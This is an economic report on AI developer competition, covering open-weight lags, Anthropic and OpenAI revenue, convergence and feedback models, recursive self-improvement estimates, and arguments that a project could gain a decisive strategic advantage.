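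Defining a market too broadly can make a pioneer look like a latecomer. Campbell's looks like a latecomer if its market is soup, which people have eaten for centuries, but perhaps not if its market is condensed soup. The best guide is what buyers saw as alternatives when the product came out. When Xerox's copier appeared in 1959, *Business Week* wrote that it would face plenty of competition from the 30 or so firms already making copying machines. This supports Golder and Tellis's choice of market definition.

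## Leads between AI developers, how long they last and what they have earned

ChatGPT made OpenAI the early leader in AI assistants while the technology and the number of customers were both changing quickly. Suarez and Lanzolla's theory predicts that such a lead may be profitable for a while but is unlikely to last. Four years later, ChatGPT is still the most popular assistant, but Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI. Models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best that either company sells.

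### How many months ahead the leaders are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lead of closed models over open-weight ones in days. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

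| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

These lags show no clear trend. They also understate the usual gap, because after each release the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

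The measured lag depends on the task. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the age of the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits a particular period. Once leaders and followers both score close to 100% on a test, it can't show a gap between them.

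Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That doesn't matter for explaining sales, because customers can't buy a private model. But the public lag understates what a developer could do with its own best system.

The lead among the closed developers changes hands quickly. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

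All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A customer waiting for a cheaper alternative needs to know the catch-up lag, which is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) used METR's estimates of task length and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, compared with every 3.9 months for open models.

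On those figures, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and open models would need only 3.1 months to reach that level. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months. But the projection deserves little weight, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and Raschka's lags don't show that kind of narrowing.

### Whether followers catch up

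Developers tend to improve most where they are furthest behind. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena's leaderboard from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories that Arena had ranked consistently, such as coding, maths and creative writing. For 12 developers that had replaced their best model at least four times, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival in each category with how much the new model improved. Their estimate, from 106 replacements, was

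improvement = developer's usual gain in that category + typical gain in that category that quarter + 0.48 × gap

A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models.

Noise in the votes could produce part of such a pattern. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, both its gap and the improvement that follows look too large. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly split 116,257 Arena votes into halves and rated the same models on each. Noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, well below 0.48. Other checks gave coefficients between 0.33 and 0.95.

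The formula lets each developer have its own normal level, and the coefficient measures how quickly a developer returns to that level, so it doesn't prove that followers will catch up. Suppose a developer is usually 50 points behind in coding and is now 90 behind. Other things being equal, its next model would remove about 19 of the 40 extra points, and three new models would remove about 34 in total. The gap would then be about 56 points, close to the usual 50.

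Separate evidence suggests that the normal gaps are shrinking. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this may reflect a longer leaderboard, since 50th place is harder to reach when there are more models. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so one company releasing many versions can't explain the crowding.

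Raman and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. They calculated the effective number of AI developers by squaring each one's share of tokens, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, give 2.6. The effective number rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026.

OpenRouter handles only part of the market and attracts people who want to switch between models. Some of its traffic goes through automatic model selection. Shares of tokens can also differ greatly from shares of spending. At the Arena prices quoted earlier, a developer that handled 10% of tokens at $40 per million would collect 95% of the spending if the other 90% went to a model that cost $0.21 per million.

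The researchers' model explains the convergence by diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar buys less improvement. They don't claim that leaderboards caused it. Suppose capability is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of total investment. A leader that has invested $10 billion is 100 points ahead of a follower that has invested $1 billion. If both spend another $1 billion, the leader gains 4 points and the follower gains 30. But if both double their total investment, each gains 30 and the gap stays at 100. Diminishing returns therefore help a follower catch up only if its total investment grows by a larger factor than the leader's, and a leader with higher revenue may be able to spend enough to prevent that.

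### How followers save time and money

A follower can learn from research papers and the weights of open models. It can also hire people who worked for the leader and know which experiments failed. Mansfield found that in ordinary manufacturing industries, detailed information about new products reached rivals within a year, and AI researchers probably spread know-how at least as quickly.

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but an outside developer can't start until the leader's model is available. Collecting the answers and training on them takes more time, so a follower that relied on distillation alone would always be somewhat behind.

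Cheaper computing and better algorithms help too, because they reduce the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached. If that cost halves at regular intervals, a follower with a smaller budget trails by roughly

lag = halving time × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

If the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every six months, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget is a year behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A budget gap that large would mean a lag of about 17 months, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind. National totals are a poor guide to what one developer spends on one model. Still, the difference suggests that Chinese developers save a lot by copying, or that costs halve in much less than six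 months.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its accounts are available in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendments. Nolan (2026) gives the latest figures in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, but it has told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

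| Quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | About $3.8 billion | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue as a share of OpenAI's | 36% | 173% | 170% |

The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The difference would have to be $7 billion, or 41% of Anthropic's revenue, for OpenAI to regain the lead. If half of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept a fifth of the money, the difference would be $1.7 billion.

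Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, is less reliable. In October, OpenAI reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

OpenAI's sales grew 2.6 times over the year, so Anthropic did not overtake it by taking most of its customers. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose by about $22 billion, and Anthropic got 72% of the increase. The market grew fivefold in that year, so most of the money came from spending that no company had won a year earlier.

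### Shares of business and consumer use

Anthropic's strength is in sales to businesses. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on access to language models through APIs, nearly double OpenAI's share (quoted in Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). Menlo invests in Anthropic, so the figure needs checking against other data.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion, or 80% of its revenue, from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the same share, it would have earned $13.6 billion from them in the third quarter, while OpenAI earned about half of its revenue, or $5 billion, from businesses. This ratio of 2.7 to 1 is higher than Menlo's, although the two companies' categories don't match exactly. Axios' *Anthropic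 faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, based on data from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' expenses.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI among businesses doesn't depend on Menlo's claims, but the 55% figure is less certain because it also requires an estimate for Google. Google sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services, and Pejic points out that this revenue doesn't appear as separate spending on models.

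*The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the consumer market fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026, while more people chose Gemini. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. A product's market share can fall while its use grows, and the share depends on whether analysts count people, visits or time. Market share is also a poor guide to revenue because most users don't pay. 金融界 puts OpenAI's paying users at just over 100 million.

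### How much of the revenue gap comes from better models

Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, so general capability can't explain why Anthropic earns 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, and amplification is undefined because the lead is zero. Anthropic had a narrower advantage from concentrating on coding tools and business customers, who pay more than most consumers.

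Changes in the relative quality of a developer's models seem to affect how quickly it grows. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Growth rates naturally fall as a company gets larger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Businesses may also use less AI in the summer, and one quarter of data is too little to separate these causes.

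Higher revenue has not yet produced much profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, and also had $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, about 19 times as much, though Pejic puts the ratio at 24. Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is much larger in operating results than in sales.

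### Network effects, data and switching costs

If assistants had strong network effects, OpenAI's larger customer base in 2025 should have helped it pull further ahead. The doubling test used earlier for telephones and search engines also suggests that direct network effects are weak. If the number of ChatGPT users doubled overnight, existing users would gain little at first, except perhaps those who share projects with colleagues. Other companies would have more reason to connect their software to ChatGPT, but they could usually connect it to rival assistants too.

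Data could matter more, because developers can learn where their models fail from users' follow-up questions and corrections. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises a paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes a possible loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improves the model. The size of that effect is uncertain. In search, the gain from extra data fell quickly once a query had a few thousand records. Assistants might gain for longer because their tasks are more varied, but measuring this would require developers' private records.

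An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations becomes more useful to that user without helping anyone else, so its memory creates a switching cost but not a network effect.

Contracts do little to hold business customers. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to those that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, less than three months of sales at that quarter's pace.

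Customers who have the right to leave may still find it hard to do so. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is so deeply embedded in companies' software development and compliance systems that replacing the model would not dislodge it. On this view, a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, but switching costs last. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through its difficult third quarter, which lends this view some support. But customers were using more AI overall, so total revenue could have grown even if they moved some of their work elsewhere.

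A better test would follow the same customers through a period when a rival had the better model. If they moved only new projects to the rival, switching costs would be high for existing work and low for new work. That would protect a developer's current sales but do little to help it win new customers.

### Concentration or commoditisation

The first argument for concentration is that AI developers have high fixed costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. A rival with the same research spending and half the revenue would spend 119% of its revenue on research alone.

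Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its third-quarter sales were running at $68 billion a year. Few companies could raise that much money, and a developer with such large commitments can't easily cut back if demand is lower than expected.

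Distribution also favours large companies. Google can offer Gemini through its search engine and smartphones. In the search experiment, setting Bing as the default increased its use well after the payments ended, so an assistant already on someone's phone may have a similar advantage. This could let Google gain users without having the best model.

The opposing case is that models will become *commodities*, products so alike that customers choose mainly on price. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. Price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, which suggests that it already faces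 some pressure.

Korinek and Vipra reported in October 2024 that at least 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. The two researchers compared this to the kind of price competition in the earlier example of two software firms, but warned that rising fixed costs and scarce chips, data and talent could still concentrate the market.

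Their warning about fixed costs has held up. Prices have not stayed close to running costs, at least for Anthropic, which took in $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving tokens in the first half of 2026. If customers considered cheaper models perfect substitutes, Anthropic could not have charged that much.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sets out four possible futures according to how interchangeable models become and how much capital developers need.

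| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who benefits most besides chip and computing suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that make and distribute applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Developers with special data or close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few leading developers |

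Gahntz argues that, of four scenarios, only Big AI justifies the valuations of the leading developers. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so power in the industry can still be concentrated when the race between developers is close.

Current spending fits the two scenarios with high capital needs, Brent Crude AI and Big AI, but the evidence for telling them apart is mixed. Anthropic's prices suggest real differences between models, while the crowded leaderboard suggests the differences are small. Both can be true if models are interchangeable for most tasks but not for the hardest ones. Mozilla's comparison suggests this pattern. Open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months earlier.

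### What a lead is worth if rivals keep catching up

A short lag can support a large revenue gap if the leader keeps renewing its lead. To estimate how large, an analyst needs to know what share of customers' spending goes on tasks that the leader's model can do and its rivals' models can't. If every developer charges the same and they split all other spending equally,

leader's extra revenue = total spending × share that needs the best model × (1 − 1 ÷ number of developers)

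Suppose three developers compete for $10 billion of spending a month, and the other two take three months to match the leader's current model.

| Share of spending that needs the best model | Leader's share of revenue | Extra revenue from one three-month lead | Extra revenue per year if the leader keeps renewing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 30% | 53% | $6 billion | $24 billion |
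| 60% | 73% | $12 billion | $48 billion |

At 30%, the leader earns more than twice as much as each rival, although it is never more than three months ahead. Renewing the lead is worthwhile only if the extra cost of leading rather than following is less than $24 billion a year.

A company can estimate the share for its own work by giving both models a sample of past tasks, weighted by what it spends on each. If the sample contains only tasks that people already give to AI, the formula could understate the value of the lead, because a better model may create demand for work that nobody had tried to automate. The formula would overstate that value if customers could wait three months for a cheaper model, or if the leader lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted its model.

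## When a lead feeds its own growth

The estimate of what a three-month lead is worth treated the rivals' catch-up time as fixed. But a leader can spend its extra revenue on chips, or use its better model to help develop the next one. Its lead grows if these gains outpace what rivals gain by copying, and otherwise shrinks.

### One equation for a gap

Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's performance divided by the follower's, so that a 10% lead is a G of 0.095. In the simplest model of feedback, the gap changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

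dG/dt = λG

The two sides converge if λ is negative and diverge if it is positive. The table shows what happens to a 10% lead.

| λ (per year) | Lead after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 8.6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.14 | 11.6% | 47% | 379% |

The sign of λ makes an enormous difference after 20 years but is hard to detect after one. With λ at 0.5, a 10% lead would become more than a millionfold lead within ten years. No real gap could follow the equation that far, so the equation shows only the direction and early speed of change.

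A gap can also last without feeding itself. Suppose λ is −0.14, but a larger home market adds 0.05 to the leader's G every year. The gap then settles where the two forces balance, at a G of 0.36, or a 43% lead. If the outside advantage ended, the lead would fade.

### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, extends this idea to several gaps that affect one another. The term describes competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can no longer restore balance. Sytsma models two competing countries or blocs, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can and stays under its operators' control.

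Let T be the gap in the quality of the two sides' AI and D the gap in how widely they use it, both in logarithms. Once any initial head start has ended,

dT/dt = λ_T × T + β × D

dD/dt = ρ × T + λ_D × D

Here λ_T and λ_D show whether each gap would grow or shrink by itself. The β term represents learning from use, and the ρ term represents better AI encouraging wider use. Both gaps close if λ_T + λ_D is negative and λ_T × λ_D is greater than β × ρ. Otherwise, a lead persists or grows.

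Suppose T and D start out equal, and each would by itself shrink at a rate of 0.2 times its size per year. If β and ρ are both 0.9, each gap grows at a rate of −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 times its size per year, so it doubles about once a year. If both are 0.1, each gap shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and halves in about seven years. The gaps grow when β and ρ are both above 0.2 and shrink when both are below it. So two leads that would each fade separately can keep each other growing, even if AI never improves itself.

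Hardware also limits deployment in the model. If the leader wants to use more AI than its data centres can run, only the AI that runs adds to learning. The hardware gap grows in proportion to the income gap, at a rate μ, because a richer side can build more. In Sytsma's example of this kind of feedback, μ is 0.1 and a hardware lead would otherwise shrink by 0.2 a year. Deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, and the gaps then grow at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7.

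The same gaps would close if μ were below about 0.036. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort. The lowest value considered, 0.003, corresponds to 0.3% of GDP, slightly less than the world was spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. On that scale, even with this strong feedback between use and quality, a lead would keep growing only if investment reached nearly 4% of GDP a year.

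### What the simulations depend on

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months, and capital moved either quickly or slowly towards the more productive side.

| Head start | Capital | Runs that converge | Runs that reach a hundredfold income gap in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
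| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. The remaining runs diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income in those runs was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ_T, which means that a lead in technology fed itself. Sytsma drew λ_T from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. A positive λ_T guarantees divergence in this model, however fast the other gaps would fade. If λ_D is negative, λ_T × λ_D is negative too, so it can't exceed β × ρ, which is never below zero. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the range Sytsma chose.

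Readers who disagree with that range can reweight the results. About 78% of runs with a positive λ_T reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

| Probability that a technology lead feeds itself | Probability of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for AI quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53.

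But 0.53 is the amount added to the logarithmic gap each year, whereas λ_T is the gap's growth relative to its size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger gaps, the lead grows faster in the model than the estimate implies. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, but a follower a few months behind might automate its research too, a few months later.

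The head starts are large too. At the top of the range, a leader gains 1.0 a year in each gap for two years, which makes its technology about seven times as good as its rival's before any feedback counts. Sytsma presents the results as ways the system could behave, not as forecasts, and the shares shouldn't be read as probabilities. The more useful result is that investment and use alone can make a lead decisive, although this happened in only 82 of the 4,000 runs.

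### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would have reached that gap without it.

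| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself | Technology lead fades by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting when the gap is already fivefold is late, because the logarithm of the gap only has to reach 2.9 times its current value for the gap to become hundredfold. If the logarithm grows continuously at 30% a year, that takes 3.5 years, compared with 6.3 years from a twofold gap. Sytsma concludes in an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* that weak action early works better than strong action late.

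The detailed results support this less consistently. When technology leads feed themselves, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if it starts early, roughly twice its success rate at a fivefold gap. When leads fade, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and its strength matters a great deal at a fivefold gap. However, leads fade in only about 80 runs.

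Denial's failure against self-feeding technology also results partly from the model's assumption that denial has a small effect. Strong denial lowers λ_T by 0.06, so a lead that fed itself at a rate of 0.30 a year still feeds itself at 0.24. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work better. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries' responses, which could help either side.

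### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether λ_T is positive depends largely on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI did all of this research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

In one example, an AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits first. Progress speeds up if each doubling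 needs less than twice the work of the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that progress would probably accelerate. Forethought's later piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimates about a 50% chance that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models.

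AI doesn't need to take over research completely for feedback to matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong it has been with people still doing much of the work. They follow one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index around the loop:

1. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% more research effort per point.
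2. Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 9% more effort should eventually make algorithms about 9% more efficient.
3. At the historical rate, that improvement raises the index by about 0.56 points.

One point therefore leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. As with market share and network effects, growth sustains itself only if each round is at least as large as the last. Here, that would take about 15% more research effort per point.

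The answer is sensitive to two uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But one recent estimate puts the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows how many further points one point brings in the first round if research effort still grows threefold a year.

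| Productivity gain from AI | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination crosses the threshold of 1. But these figures are averages since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the stronger models that developers have released since Claude Opus 4.8.

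Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a commentary and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The evidence suggests that the feedback is real and getting stronger, but nobody has shown it to be self-sustaining.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Several things could keep the feedback below the threshold or end a period of acceleration. For example, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose half the computation used to train a model goes to a process that AI can't improve. Even if AI reduced the other half to nothing, training would become only twice as efficient.

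Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. A fixed stock of chips may be enough if AI researchers can replace experiments with careful reasoning, but if every idea needs a large experiment, adding researchers lengthens the queue for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which is the case using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. Better algorithms may also show their full value only in larger training runs, which require more chips.

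The time it takes to develop a new model separately limits how fast a lead can grow. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. The result, R, is similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic, and improvements amplify one another when it is above 1. But each improvement has to go into a new model before it can help with research. If that takes τ years, the effect can't grow faster than a rate of ln(R) ÷ τ per year. With R at 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however many AI researchers are at work.

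R also falls as the easiest discoveries run out, so a period of acceleration may be temporary, though it might still last long enough to matter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

### Revenue that buys computing power

The second loop runs through money. Suppose a 1% better model brings in a% more revenue, 1% more revenue pays for b% more computing power, and 1% more computing power makes the next model c% better. The strength of the loop is then a × b × c, where a is the amplification defined at the start of this report.

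Suppose amplification is 10 and c is 0.1. If a developer pays for all its computing out of revenue, b is 1 and the loop is just strong enough to keep a lead from fading. If b is 0.5, repeated reinvestment increases a 1% advantage to only 2%. Steep markets therefore make reinvestment more powerful, but diminishing returns to computing power can cancel the effect.

Anthropic's spending on future models shows that the loop exists. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI developers spend has come from investors rather than customers. A developer with less revenue can therefore keep up as long as investors believe in it. Investor funding could also help the leader, if investors prefer to back whoever is ahead.

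Reinvestment widens a gap more slowly than feedback through software because turning money into computing power takes time. According to the sources Sytsma uses, a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. In the simulations, reinvestment typically took 14.5 years to produce a hundredfold gap, compared with about 10 years where technology leads fed their own growth.

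The two loops can also combine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields. Growth became explosive within six years. But this result is about total growth, which can explode without one developer pulling far ahead of the others.

### When the whole field accelerates

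Burtsev shows that improvements can amplify across a group of developers even if no developer could sustain the process alone. One developer's advance gives the others better tools, and their advances eventually help the first.

The same equations describe the gap between two similar developers if we ignore delays. Each developer gets feedback k from its own improvements and s from its rival's, measured so that 1 exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. Overall progress amplifies itself if k + s is above 1, but the gap widens only if k − s is above 1.

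| Own feedback (k) | Feedback from rival (s) | Overall progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Amplifies | Shrinks |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | Amplifies | Shrinks |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | Amplifies | Widens |

In the second row, each developer could keep accelerating on its own, and the gap still closes. So evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show that the leader will pull away. Whether it does also depends on how much rivals learn from the leader. A leader could reduce s by keeping its best model for internal research, though it would give up the revenue from selling that model.

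Acceleration can still make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Suppose a follower is always three months behind. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose it might, the same three-month lead makes its software eight times as efficient. The efficiency gap shrinks when progress slows, but the leader may have used its advantage by then.

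### Testing whether a gap is converging

An analyst applies the convergence test by measuring the same gap at regular intervals, taking logarithms and checking whether larger gaps tend to be followed by more widening or more narrowing. A test of this kind on Arena's leaderboard found that developers tend to return towards their usual gaps. Capability, revenue and computing power need separate tests, because a follower can match the leader's models while falling behind in data centres.

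OpenAI had a large revenue lead over Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it. If reinvestment had been the dominant force, that lead should have widened. A positive λ can't reverse a lead, so something else outweighed any feedback from OpenAI's larger revenue.

The test can mislead when conditions change. A few quarters of widening may come from a single large investment that the lead did not bring about. And past convergence is weak evidence about a feedback loop that is only starting to form. As Burtsev points out, rapid progress doesn't prove that improvements are amplifying one another, and amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress. An analyst should therefore also track the individual links in the loop, such as how much research each new model does and how much of its computing a developer pays for from its own revenue.

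## From a capability lead to strategic power

A self-reinforcing lead could make a developer very rich without giving it any power over a rival government. Strategic power is the ability to get what one wants even when others resist. Its extreme form is what Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might never use this advantage, or might try to use it and fail.

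### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argues that whether one project gains a large advantage over the others depends largely on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If the transition takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts, and for a while only the leader has AI that can plan and invent far better than any person. If the transition takes five years, a six-month lead is only a tenth of that time, and several projects are likely to go through the transition together.

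Sceptics reply that sudden jumps in technology are rare. They expect AI progress to be steady and spread across many competitors, as in the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. On this view, no single project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the sceptics' forecast for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

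Kokotajlo argued from military history. New ships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910, which implies a 91% chance of winning. He also thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was.

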